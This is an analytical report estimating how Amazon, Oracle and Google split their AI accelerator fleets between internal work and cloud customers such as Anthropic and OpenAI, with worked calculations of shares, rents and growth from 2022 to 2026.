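Amazon and Oracle both rent large numbers of accelerators to other companies that develop AI. At the end of 2025, Amazon owned about 2.5 million H100e and Oracle just over 1 million. Oracle does little with its accelerators except rent them out. Amazon's split between internal use and cloud customers is harder to estimate, because Amazon also trains its own models and runs the Alexa voice assistant and a huge online store.

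### Anthropic's share of Trainium2

The best evidence on Amazon concerns one chip, its own Trainium2. Epoch AI compares the power that Anthropic's Trainium2 chips would need with the power that all of them would need:

Anthropic's share = (Anthropic's total power × Trainium2's part of it) ÷ (number of Trainium2 chips × power per chip)

Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that each chip draws 871 watts, including a share of the server and other equipment, so together they would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. Anthropic's total capacity was about 1.4 gigawatts, according to OpenAI's memo. If half of that was Trainium2, Anthropic had 0.7 of the 1.2 gigawatts, or 58%.

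Epoch AI uses this result to check that its assumptions are plausible, and it shouldn't be read as a measurement. The table shows the result recalculated with the ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for Anthropic's total power and Trainium2's share of that power.

| Anthropic's total power | If 35% was Trainium2 | If 50% was Trainium2 | If 70% was Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 gigawatts | 29% | 42% | 58% |
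| 1.4 gigawatts | 41% | 58% | 82% |
| 1.9 gigawatts | 55% | 79% | 111% |

Anthropic can't have used 111% of the chips, so the two inputs can't both have been at the top of their intervals. The chip count is also from early 2026, while Anthropic's capacity is from December 2025. If Amazon had only 1.2 million Trainium2 chips running in December, the central result would be 67%.

### Project Rainier

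Counting chips at individual sites gives a second estimate. Project Rainier is a group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic, with its main campus in Indiana. In October 2025 Amazon announced that Rainier had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for building and running Claude. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the project was "specific for Anthropic", according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025).

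Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus had about 700,000 chips by the end of the year, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. That is half of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. The Mississippi site, which probably also serves Anthropic, had about 305,000 chips, equivalent to around 200,000 H100s, or another 22% of the total. Anthropic's share was therefore about 50% if it used only the Indiana campus and 72% if it used all of both sites.

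The 58% falls between those figures, but the two methods are not fully independent, because Epoch AI based its assumption that Trainium2 supplied half of Anthropic's power partly on the size of Rainier. A share of 72% is also possible. Trainium2 would then have supplied about 63% of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts, which is still within Epoch AI's interval.

The Indiana campus gained around 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. Jassy said in October 2025 that he hoped Trainium3, the next version, would give other customers a chance to rent large clusters.

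### The rest of Amazon's fleet

The 58% covers only Trainium2, which provided about 920,000 H100e, just over a third of the computing power Amazon owned. Most of the remaining 1.6 million H100e were Nvidia GPUs. Applying 58% to the whole fleet would give Anthropic 1.45 million H100e, but Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had only 1.19 million from all its suppliers.

Anthropic's 0.7 gigawatts of Trainium2 equal about 530,000 H100e. Their share of Amazon's operational fleet depends on a guess about how many of Amazon's other chips were running. If 70% of the fleet was running, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Google, Amazon had about 2 million H100e in operation, and Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were 26% of that. Anthropic also rented Nvidia GPUs from Amazon, so its full share was higher. It would have been 59% if Amazon had supplied every chip Anthropic used, but Google supplied many of them.

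Amazon may take longer to put its GPUs into service than this assumes. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes allegations that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks each month in 2026 while some sites had no electricity for them. If only half of the non-Trainium2 chips were running at the end of 2025, the operational fleet was about 1.7 million H100e.

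Amazon's fleet is easier to count than Microsoft's in one respect, because Amazon depends much less on neoclouds. In October 2026, Jassy said that most of Amazon's capacity is "either owned or long-leased" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He put the operating margin on neocloud capacity about 35 percentage points lower.

### Amazon's own uses

Amazon trains a family of models called Nova. PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* cites a July 2026 Business Insider report that the company was phasing out several in-house models and reorganizing its teams to compete at the frontier. Amazon scaled back models including Nova Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas, and moved engineers to a smaller number of advanced projects, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Narrows AI Ambitions as Retail Rivalry Intensifies*. Retiring a model frees the chips that run it, but training one frontier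 model can take more chips than training several smaller ones, so Nova won't necessarily use fewer chips.

Amazon's consumer products are a growing use of its accelerators. The company expanded Alexa+, the newer version of its assistant, to Mexico, the UK, Italy and Spain in early 2026. Millward reports that more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping over 12 months and that interactions rose nearly sixfold from a year earlier. Amazon has not said how many accelerators these products need.

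Amazon's retail business had more than 160 AI projects underway in early 2025, including some in logistics. According to Data Center Dynamics' summary of internal documents obtained by Business Insider, some retail employees waited months for GPUs in early 2024, which held up new projects. Throughout the second half of that year, the division was short of more than 1,000 servers with eight H100s each. That is just over 8,000 chips, or about 4% of the Nvidia chips that Omdia estimates Amazon bought in 2024. The retail division evidently did not get priority for the chips Amazon bought.

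In July 2024 Amazon started Project Greenland, a central system for sharing GPUs among its retail teams. It tracks how many GPUs each project uses, lends out idle servers, and takes chips back, even from approved projects, when a more valuable project needs them. Amazon wrote in its guidelines that GPUs are "too valuable to be given out on a first-come, first-served basis". To qualify, a project must be approved, be ready to start, and have a timeline for its expected benefits. Amazon then ranks projects partly by financial return per GPU.

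That ranking can favor small projects. Suppose a delivery-routing model needs 800 GPUs and would earn $8 million, while a fraud detector needs 100 and would earn $2 million. The fraud detector would earn less in total but would get its chips first, because it would earn $20,000 per GPU, compared with $10,000 for the routing model.

An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider in 2025 that the shortage was over, but a year later engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, faced new limits. *Agentic AI新趋势*, an article by 董 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, summarizes a report by The Information that AWS executives told engineers in May 2026 to save as much computing as they could. The executives wanted EC2, the service that rents out servers, to be able to meet all its customers' needs. The instruction covered AI chips, but most of the examples concern ordinary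 processors, for which some engineers waited days instead of hours. AWS replied that it could still meet the needs of the vast majority of its internal and external customers.

### How much of Amazon's fleet cloud customers use

Revenue gives a rough estimate of outside use. In April 2026 Jassy put AWS's AI revenue for the first quarter at an annual rate of more than $15 billion, in a shareholder letter published by Amazon. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Bedrock, Amazon's hosted inference service, accounted for $5.5 billion of that. The calculation treats the other $9.5 billion as rent for chips:

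- Bedrock: $5.5 billion ÷ $26 million per megawatt is about 210 megawatts. At Trainium2's efficiency, that is 160,000 H100e.
- Rented chips: $9.5 billion would rent 640,000 H100e at $1.70 an hour each, or 940,000 at $1.15, the price implied by Anthropic's spending in late 2025.

Cloud customers would then have used 0.8 to 1.1 million H100e, or 40% to 55% of the 2 million Amazon may have been running. That would leave 0.9 to 1.2 million for Amazon itself, which seems too high. Amazon's retail division expected to spend about $5.7 billion on AWS in 2025. Even if it spent all of that on accelerators, it could have rented only about 380,000 H100e at $1.70 an hour each, and it must have spent much of the money on ordinary servers and storage.

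Ontiveros and colleagues also estimate that Microsoft uses more capacity for its own AI work than Amazon does. Microsoft's own use was probably below 700,000 H100e. If Amazon's was too, outside customers had at least 65% of the 2 million. The two results could both be roughly right if many of Amazon's GPUs were not yet running, if large customers paid less than $1.15 an hour, or if Amazon leaves some chip rentals out of its AI revenue.

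Outside customers therefore probably use most of Amazon's running accelerators. The main uncertainty is the scale of Amazon's model development, which Epoch AI doesn't know but says could be quite large.

### The October 2026 earnings call

Jassy did not give a split on the October call, but he said AWS was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds, which would come to 2.25 million a year. Amazon (2026) reported in April that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months, over half of them Trainium. Amazon was therefore adding chips only slightly faster than before, although newer chips each provide more computing power.

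Jassy said customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. He also said inference brought in well over half of AWS's AI revenue. Inference may use a smaller share of the chips.

AWS has largely sold out of the capacity it offers under large long-term contracts through 2027 and has allocated part of its 2028 capacity, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). It reserves some capacity for Bedrock and for customers who rent by the hour, though some hourly customers still reported trouble getting ordinary servers.

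Jassy also said Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027 (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Any chips it sells outright will not be part of its own fleet, as with Google's TPU sales.

### OpenAI's contracts with Amazon

OpenAI became a significant AWS customer later than Anthropic did. When OpenAI and Amazon signed a contract in 2025, Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* argued that Amazon was letting OpenAI "jump the line" for new capacity. OpenAI probably had only a small part of Amazon's fleet at the end of that year, because Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers.

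Amazon and OpenAI signed a much larger deal in February 2026. Jassy valued OpenAI's commitment at over $100 billion, and OpenAI agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027. At Trainium2's efficiency, 2 gigawatts would provide 1.5 million H100e, not far below what OpenAI used from all its suppliers at the end of 2025, and newer Trainium chips should provide more from the same power.

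Anthropic's expansion with Amazon, signed in April, covers up to 5 gigawatts. Together the two developers could take 7 gigawatts. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power for all its services in 2025, so supplying both in full would take almost two years at that pace.

Amazon's chip business already depends heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon had more than $225 billion in Trainium commitments in April 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). OpenAI's commitment of $100 billion and Anthropic's of at least $110 billion would make up about 93% of that total if both were entirely for Trainium. The true share may be lower, since the contracts may also cover other chips and services.

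AWS's total backlog, $578 billion in October 2026, is less concentrated. OpenAI accounts for $100 billion (17%) and Anthropic for 19%, leaving up to 64% for other customers and ordinary cloud services.

### Oracle: almost all for customers

Epoch AI describes cloud computing as the primary use of Oracle's AI chips. Oracle trains no frontier model and sells almost no hosted inference, so its cloud share hardly depends on how cloud use is defined.

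Oracle's other internal use of AI chips is for its own database and business software, which can include AI features. This probably takes a small share of its chips. Oracle had perhaps 750,000 H100e running at the end of 2025. If its software used 40,000, twice the size of the cluster on which xAI trained Grok 2, that would be about 5%. Even 75,000 would leave 90% for cloud customers. Some of Oracle's work may also run on other companies' hardware, since Amazon (2026) listed Oracle among the companies that signed new AWS agreements in the third quarter.

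A few large customers could fill a fleet of this size. OpenAI is the largest known one, and subtracting the chips it gets elsewhere from its total gives a very rough range for its use of Oracle's fleet. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e in total at the end of 2025, including about 110,000 from CoreWeave and between 900,000 and 1.5 million from Microsoft. That leaves 130,000 to 730,000 from Oracle, or 17% to 97% of Oracle's running chips. The top of that range is partly circular, because the low estimate for Microsoft assumed that Oracle's whole running fleet served OpenAI.

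The clearest physical example is a campus in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle operates for OpenAI. In September 2026, it was the only operational campus in Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers. Epoch AI described it then as less powerful than Amazon's Indiana campus, which had about 670,000 H100e by the middle of the year. If Epoch AI meant computing power, Abilene had fewer H100e than the Indiana campus. If it meant electricity, Abilene could have had more, because Nvidia's GB200s provide about 60% more computing per megawatt than Trainium2. A GB200 site with the same power as the Indiana campus would have almost 1.1 million H100e, about as much as Oracle's entire fleet at the end of 2025. These are upper limits, but they show how a single site for one customer could change the makeup of Oracle's fleet.

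Oracle's other large contracts are also with AI developers. Meta reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $20 billion, though neither the deal nor its length is confirmed. If the contract lasts six years, Meta would pay about $3.3 billion a year, enough to rent roughly 280,000 H100e at $1.34 an hour, the central price Epoch AI assumes for Meta. The contract was probably not running at scale by the end of 2025. xAI may still be using the H100s it rented from Oracle in 2024.

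Future commitments may be even more concentrated than current use. A contract as large as OpenAI's with Microsoft would dominate the backlog of a smaller cloud company like Oracle long before most of the chips arrived.

### When one customer leaves

Two firms that rent out the same share of their chips can face very different risks. Suppose two firms each run 1 million H100e and rent out 80% of them. The first has 100 customers with 8,000 H100e each, and the second has one customer with 800,000. If a customer fails, the first firm has to find a new use for 0.8% of its fleet and the second for 80%.

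Amazon and Oracle are both somewhere between these extremes.

| | Amazon | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Running at the end of 2025 | about 2 million H100e | about 750,000 H100e |
| Share used by cloud customers | at least 40%, probably most | probably more than 90% |
| Largest known customer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| That customer's share of running chips | 26% to 59% | 17% to 97% |
| Main internal uses for freed chips | Nova, Alexa, retail | its own software |

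The ranges are too wide to show which company depended more on its largest customer. But if that customer gave up its chips, Amazon could move them to its own teams or to Bedrock, while Oracle would have to find other renters for nearly all of them. If OpenAI rented half of Oracle's running fleet and left, Oracle would lose about $5.6 billion a year in rent at $1.70 per H100e-hour. If Oracle then rented all the chips to new customers at $1.30, it would still lose $1.3 billion a year.

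Oracle does have one advantage, because almost any AI developer can use its Nvidia GPUs. Trainium customers have to adapt their software, although Ontiveros and colleagues say that moving a model to the chip usually takes only days.

Amazon depends on Anthropic for more than chip rentals. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that at least 80% to 90% of Bedrock's customers use Anthropic's models. Losing any one of these customers would hardly matter, but many would be affected at once if Claude became unavailable. Amazon reduced this risk in 2026 by adding OpenAI's models to Bedrock. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic and recorded $16.8 billion in gains from that investment in the first quarter of 2026, so if Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both a customer and part of its investment.

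Long contracts protect chip owners only while their customers can pay. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon runs for about ten years, until April 2036, but Jassy puts a chip's useful life at five to six years. Amazon will therefore have to buy new hardware during the contract and rely on Anthropic to pay for it later.

During a shortage, either company could probably find new users for freed chips quickly. That would be harder if the customer had failed because demand for AI had fallen, since other developers would also need fewer chips. Anthropic's Trainium2 chips alone came to 530,000 H100e at the end of 2025, about two-thirds of everything CoreWeave was running.

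## How a firm decides who gets its chips

Oracle has few internal teams that compete with its customers for chips. Google has to choose between its customers and its own work, because the chips that Anthropic rents could also train Gemini. Google's leaders have described in unusual detail how they make this choice. The first decisions come two to three years before a chip starts running, and the last come hours before.

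### Planning years ahead

Google builds its own data centers, so it has to forecast its needs two to three years ahead. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said in October 2026 that "the compute we have today is a function of decisions I made in 2024" (Dominguez, 2026, *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*). Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, gave a similar reason for investing early when she told a conference, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

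Pichai said in April 2026 on John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, that Google Cloud plans the capacity it will need and that Google funds this plan alongside its internal needs. Google therefore first divides the chips when it budgets for them, before they exist. Cloud's plan takes account of forecasts, signs of customer demand and existing contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026).

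The forecasts for 2026 turned out far too low. Pichai said every company now wishes it had planned for twice as much computing. 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈* reports one reason from the same October interview: even a year earlier, people had not yet begun giving AI agents long tasks on a large scale.

Google can't fix such a mistake quickly by spending more. When Collison suggested in April that Google could not spend $400 billion in 2026 even if it wanted to, Pichai replied that the company could not find enough electricians. He also pointed to slow building permits and limited supplies of memory and silicon wafers. The leading memory makers, he said, could not raise output dramatically in the short term.

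### Promising chips to customers

The cloud division sells part of the new capacity while it is still being built. "Anything we commit to a customer is sacrosanct," Pichai said on Cheeky Pint, so Google's own teams can't use those chips.

These promises cover a large part of Google's future supply. SemiAnalysis' *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* estimates that more than 20% of the TPUs shipping between July 2026 and December 2027 will go to Anthropic under long contracts. Pichai said that by October 2026, a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity from Google for 2027.

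### Dividing what is left

Pichai spends at least an hour a week on how Google allocates its AI computing, and he can see how much each project and team uses. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, also described regular executive meetings on the subject in Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*. Kurian has an interest in both Google's own use and its cloud customers' use, because his team builds the infrastructure for all of Alphabet and runs the cloud business.

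On Alphabet's July 2026 earnings call, Pichai said that the first priority was having enough chips to compete in frontier AI development. *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (Haranas, 2026) quotes him as saying that Google was also trying to keep as many chips as possible for its consumer products and for the models it sells to businesses. For customers who wanted the hardware itself, Google was increasingly looking to place TPUs in their own data centers or those of other companies, as in a project with the investment firm Blackstone. Microsoft, by contrast, puts Copilot ahead of research and Azure customers last.

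Pichai added that for most cloud customers, Google uses its chips mainly to run its own models. If he meant most of Cloud's chips, Gemini's share of the Cloud half was well above the 35% that Epoch AI assumed for the end of 2025. But he may have meant most customers by number, and a few AI developers can rent more chips than thousands of ordinary businesses.

The order in which a firm commits its chips affects how many each group gets. Suppose that in 2024 a firm plans to have 4 million H100e in 2026. It sets aside 1.5 million for its lab, signs contracts with outside customers for 1 million, and leaves 1.5 million for everyone else. By 2026 the lab wants 3 million and the other users without contracts want 4 million, so total demand is 8 million, twice the supply. The contract customers still get their full 1 million. If the firm gives the lab priority over users without contracts and raises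 its allocation to 2 million, the lab is still 1 million short. The other users get the remaining 1 million, a quarter of what they want.

### Finding and selling capacity at short notice

Some chips become free for a few hours at a time. Kurian explained that people ask chatbots and search engines fewer questions at night, so some TPUs would sit idle for part of each day if Google made them only for itself. Google instead sells those hours at spot prices, the rates for capacity that is available now but not guaranteed to last.

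Suppose a chatbot needs 100,000 H100e during the day but only 60,000 for eight hours at night. The owner can sell the other 40,000 for those eight hours, which comes to 320,000 H100e-hours a night. At an assumed spot price of $1 per H100e-hour, that brings in about $117 million a year. The computing sold equals what about 13,300 H100e provide around the clock, which is useful but small next to a contract like Anthropic's.

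Demand can also jump at short notice. People used almost 25 trillion tokens on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model in its first 72 hours, about three times as many as on Gemini 3.0 over the same period. That averages 5.8 billion tokens a minute, more than a third of the 16 billion a minute that Kurian gave for Google's Gemini business in April. Google was short of capacity while serving this demand. Over the previous year, it had also leased computing for short periods to help some of its cloud customers.

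### Does research really come first?

Pichai gave his clearest statement on priorities in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz on *Big Technology Podcast*, released on October 20, 2026. According to EconoTimes, he said that Google allocates computing to DeepMind's research and frontier models first, then plans for its other businesses. He called having enough computing for the frontier "non-negotiable". In 龙's fuller account, Pichai said that the cloud business is giving up short-term revenue at any given moment to support this work. EconoTimes quotes him as saying "forgoing short-term revenues".

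Some of Google's researchers give a quite different account. In the summer of 2025 Andrew Dai, then at Google's AI lab, noticed that Gemini could not make sense of photographs he had taken of a board game. He wanted to build a model that understood images better, but decided he would have to leave Google to get enough computing. *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Star, also cites current and former employees who said computing went mostly to high-priority projects such as improving Gemini. AI researchers sometimes felt they were losing out to paying customers.

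The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* attributes the competition for chips to Google's deals with Anthropic and Meta. Those deals can't fully explain it, because Dai faced the same problem before Google signed its large Anthropic contract in October 2025. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* reports that CNBC later found similar frustration among researchers.

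Both accounts can be true. Pichai promised priority to frontier development, which mainly means the next Gemini model, so a researcher with an unproven idea about images may get low priority. Contracts also protect customers if Google's priorities change later. Researchers can therefore see Anthropic using chips that they need, even if DeepMind gets priority for every chip that Google hasn't already promised. Pichai also told Kantrowitz that some scarcity was good for his researchers because it pushed them to find more efficient methods.

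Woo and Liu report in *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* that the chip shortage caused tension inside Google and forced Google Cloud to turn down deals with outside customers. Their report supports Pichai's claim about lost revenue.

The two accounts would conflict if Google had signed a new contract for chips it needed to train its next main model. SemiAnalysis suspects that Kurian recently won a major political fight inside Google, so the lab may not win every dispute. Pichai had reason to stress research in October because he was answering suggestions that Google had given up on the frontier. He didn't say how many chips research received or how much revenue Google lost, so outsiders can't check how strictly the company follows his rule.

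### What a chip is worth in each use

If a firm had no contracts, it could maximize the value of its fleet with a simple rule. It would keep moving chips from one use to another until:

value of the last chip-hour in research = value of the last chip-hour in the cloud

The value of the last chip matters because each additional chip is usually less useful than the one before. A lab gives its first chips to its best experiments and later ones to weaker ideas.

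Suppose a firm has 1 million H100e. The first chip-hour in its research lab is worth $5, and the value of an additional chip-hour falls by 50 cents for every 100,000 H100e the lab has. Cloud customers will rent any number of chips at $1.50 an hour. The firm should give the lab 700,000 H100e, because at that point another chip-hour in research is also worth $1.50. If the rental price rises to $3, the lab should get only 400,000.

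A contract can prevent the firm from reaching the best division. Suppose it has already rented out 500,000 H100e for several years at $1.50 an hour each, leaving the lab with the other 500,000. Another chip-hour would be worth $2.50 to the lab, but the firm can't take back the rented chips. Giving the lab another 200,000 H100e would have gained the firm an average of 50 cents an hour on each one, or about $880 million a year.

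In practice, no one knows how much value one more chip would add to research. Renting out a chip brings in money within months, while an experiment may take years to earn anything, or never do so. Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that he judges long-term projects partly by intuition, imagining how large a market could be in five to ten years. He also described to Kantrowitz two benefits of research that don't appear in current revenue. A company at the frontier sees new AI abilities earlier and can prepare for them, and it can use its best model to help build the next one.

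Google doesn't have to recalculate the value of frontier research whenever rents change if it treats that research as "non-negotiable". This protects experiments that would lose chips if Google compared only this year's revenue, but protecting them costs more as rents rise. If the firm in the example kept 700,000 H100e in research after the price had doubled to $3, it would give up about $2 billion a year compared with the best split of its chips. There would be no real loss if the firm had underestimated the value of its research.

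### What it costs to keep 100,000 H100e

The rent that a firm gives up is easier to calculate:

rent forgone = H100e kept × hours × rental price

At $1.50 per H100e per hour, a firm that keeps 100,000 H100e for research for a year gives up 100,000 × 8,760 × $1.50, or about $1.3 billion, in cloud revenue. Nearly all of that would have been extra profit, because the firm has already bought the chips and pays for their electricity whoever uses them.

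The result depends on the price, and prices in late 2026 may be much higher than $1.50.

| Price per H100e-hour | Where the price comes from | Rent forgone in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.15 | Anthropic's estimated spending, late 2025 | $1.0 billion |
| $1.50 | a round figure for long contracts | $1.3 billion |
| $1.70 | OpenAI's estimated spending, late 2025 | $1.5 billion |
| $4.50 | Google's deal with SpaceX, from October 2026 | $3.9 billion |

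The SpaceX price is the most recent and is what Google pays for extra capacity. If Google moved 100,000 H100e from research to customers and rented that much less from SpaceX, it would save $3.9 billion a year. It probably couldn't charge customers $4.50 on a long contract, because buyers expect newer chips to make computing cheaper. A fair range for late 2026 is therefore $1.3 billion to $3.9 billion a year, or 1% to 3% of Google Cloud's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

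### Why Google rents chips to a rival

Google needs the income from labs that use its TPUs. According to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in its July results, largely because of its AI investments. Kurian said that this income helps pay for Google's own research. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $16.6 billion a year, roughly 8% of the $200 billion that Alphabet expects to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026.

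Kurian also argued that outside customers make Google a larger buyer of chips, which gets it better terms from suppliers. Suppose Google wants 3 million H100e for itself, and ordering another 2 million for customers cuts the price of every chip by 5%. Google's budget for its own 3 million would then buy about 158,000 more. During a shortage, Google may not be able to use the saving to buy extra chips, because suppliers may have none left to sell.

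Selling night hours is also a weaker argument when Google's own researchers are waiting for chips, because they could run some of their experiments then. Spot sales make more sense for hours that no internal team can use.

Google also owns part of Anthropic. Elad Gil, an investor who interviewed Pichai with Collison, put the stake at around 10%. Pichai described such investments as a good use of spare capital. If Anthropic takes customers from Gemini, Google gets some of the money back through the value of its Anthropic shares.

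Google gets more back through rent. Suppose a business spends $100 on Claude that it would otherwise have spent on Gemini. Anthropic spent about 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026. If a third of that went to Google, Google would receive about $18 in rent. That is much less than the $100 it lost, although Google would also avoid the cost of running Gemini for that customer. If Anthropic had rented all its chips from Amazon, Google would have lost the same sale and received no rent. Renting to a rival is therefore easier to justify if the rival could get the chips elsewhere.

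### Is it zero-sum?

In the Stratechery interview, Kurian rejected the idea that giving chips to one group means taking them from another, calling it "an overly simplistic view". He argued that sales to outsiders can also benefit Google's own teams, because they pay for research, lower the cost of chips and make use of hours when chips would sit idle.

Over a few months, Google mostly can't give cloud customers more chips without leaving fewer for its own work. It decided on most of its current supply in 2024, and a TPU being used for Claude can't train Gemini at the same time. Using idle hours and more efficient software frees only a little capacity. Google can also rent chips from SpaceX, but then other companies can't use them. Kurian himself said there's "never enough" computing. Pichai has said that the cloud business forgoes revenue to support research, which would make little sense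 if both could have the same chips.

Over several years, Kurian has a better case, because Google can order more chips once a customer has promised to pay for them. The effect on Google's own teams is:

chips lost to internal teams = chips promised to the customer − extra chips that the contract makes possible

Suppose Google would have ordered 4 million H100e for itself, and Anthropic then signs a contract for 2 million. If Google can raise its order to 6 million, its own teams lose nothing, and they may gain if the larger order lowers the price. But if suppliers can deliver only 5 million, the contract adds just 1 million chips to the order, and Google's teams get 3 million instead of 4 million.

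Limited supplies of memory and wafers make the second case more likely in 2026 and 2027. Gil suggested to Pichai that a limited supply of components might give each company roughly its proportional share, and Pichai called this a reasonable way to think about it. If Google got more of that supply, its own teams and Anthropic could both gain, but other companies would have fewer chips.

When Google places TPUs in a customer's data center, the customer provides the building and electricity, and Google gets paid without investing as much itself. But Kurian said these TPUs come from the same global allocation as the ones Google keeps. Selling a TPU to Anthropic therefore takes little from DeepMind when Google is short of power or cash, but when Google is short of TPUs, DeepMind loses a chip just as it would if Google had rented that chip to Anthropic.

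## How the division has moved since 2022

Google's published figures cover only 2025 and 2026, and no hyperscaler published a split for 2022 to 2024. The best substitute is the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic rented. Neither company owns many chips, so when they use a larger share of the world's running chips, chip owners as a group are renting more of their hardware to outside AI developers. But OpenAI and Anthropic may have displaced smaller cloud customers rather than the owners' own work.

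### The series, year by year

| End of year | OpenAI's power | OpenAI's H100e | Anthropic's H100e | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | unknown | perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 | unknown | very weak |
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | about 100,000 | unknown | fair for OpenAI |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 384,000 | 209,000 | good for OpenAI, fair for Anthropic |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | good for OpenAI, fair for Anthropic |
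| 2026 | 5 to 6 gigawatts | 5.5 to 6.7 million | 4 to 5.5 million | forecasts only |

The 2022 figure is an average for the year, estimated from the cost of one training run. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, Dean (2025) estimates that training GPT-4 in mid-2022 cost around $100 million. Dean assumes this was 20% to 40% of OpenAI's computing bill, which implies a bill of $250 million to $500 million. At $3 per H100e-hour, roughly what an H100 rented for in 2023, that would rent 10,000 to 19,000 H100e for a year.

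The series is much more reliable from 2023 on because OpenAI has disclosed its own power capacity. The 2023 figure of 0.2 gigawatts is rounded and could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, an error of up to 25%. For 2024, the same rounding gives an error of up to about 8%. Power roughly tripled each year, and computing power grew about fourfold because chips also became more efficient.

Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so it estimated the company's computing capacity from reported cloud spending. Anthropic's bills for 2024 and 2025 suggest it was then spending about $3.6 billion a year. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that pays for 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

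### The renters' share of the world's chips

Calculating a share also requires a world total, and the early totals are poor. Epoch AI's data on chip owners have weaker coverage before 2023 and leave out Google's TPUs until that year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100e sold, and that 2025 additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. These figures imply a stock of 6.7 million at the end of 2024 and only 1.7 million at the end of 2023, while Dean's estimate for the end of 2023 is 4 million. OpenAI's 100,000 H100e were therefore roughly 2.5% to 6% of all chips sold by then, and that range is too wide to serve as the starting point for a trend.

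For 2024 and 2025 the calculation is more useful:

combined share = (OpenAI's H100e + Anthropic's H100e) ÷ world's running H100e

The table is based on the assumption that the delay between selling and running a chip, and the fraction of the stock that was running, were the same in both years. On that basis, the world total for 2024 is a third of the total for 2025.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
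|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 593,000 | 2.93 million | 4.9-fold |
| World running, one-quarter delay | 5.3 million | 16 million | 3-fold |
| Combined share | 11% | 18% | 1.6-fold |
| World running, two-quarter delay | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Combined share | 15% | 24% | 1.6-fold |

The delay changes the share but not its growth. But if the stock grew faster in 2024 than in 2025, as the backward calculation suggests, less of it was running at the end of 2024. The shares for that year would then be about 12% and 17%, and their growth would be closer to 1.5-fold.

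A more serious reason for doubt is that Anthropic's 2024 figure comes from spending and its 2025 figure from power. If spending is used for both companies in both years, OpenAI goes from 506,000 to 1.64 million H100e, and Anthropic from 209,000 to about 720,000 at $1.70 an hour. Their combined share then rises much less, from 13% to 15% with a one-quarter delay. That probably understates the change, because Anthropic's Trainium chips and TPUs seem to have cost less than $1.70 an hour. Based on OpenAI's power disclosures, the best evidence in the series, its own share rose from 7% to 11%. The combined share very likely rose in 2025, by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.6, and the upper half of that range fits the evidence better.

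None of this shows a matching shift inside any one hyperscaler, and the cloud share that Google forecast barely changed between 2025 and 2026.

### What drove the change

The demand began with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, as cloud companies and AI developers tried to buy chips at once. OpenAI's revenue rose from about $1 billion in 2023 to around $4 billion in 2024, according to Dean's figures.

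Revenue then grew faster than the supply of chips. While the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about tenfold, to roughly $9 billion. It had passed $30 billion by April 2026, as Anthropic announced when it expanded its deal with Google, and was above $65 billion by the end of July.

Investors must have covered much of Anthropic's computing bill in 2025, when it spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing and took in only $4.5 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about $2 of revenue for each dollar of computing. Customers could now largely support the growth that investors had paid for, and Anthropic could outbid buyers whose revenue was growing more slowly. The hourly price of GPUs rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

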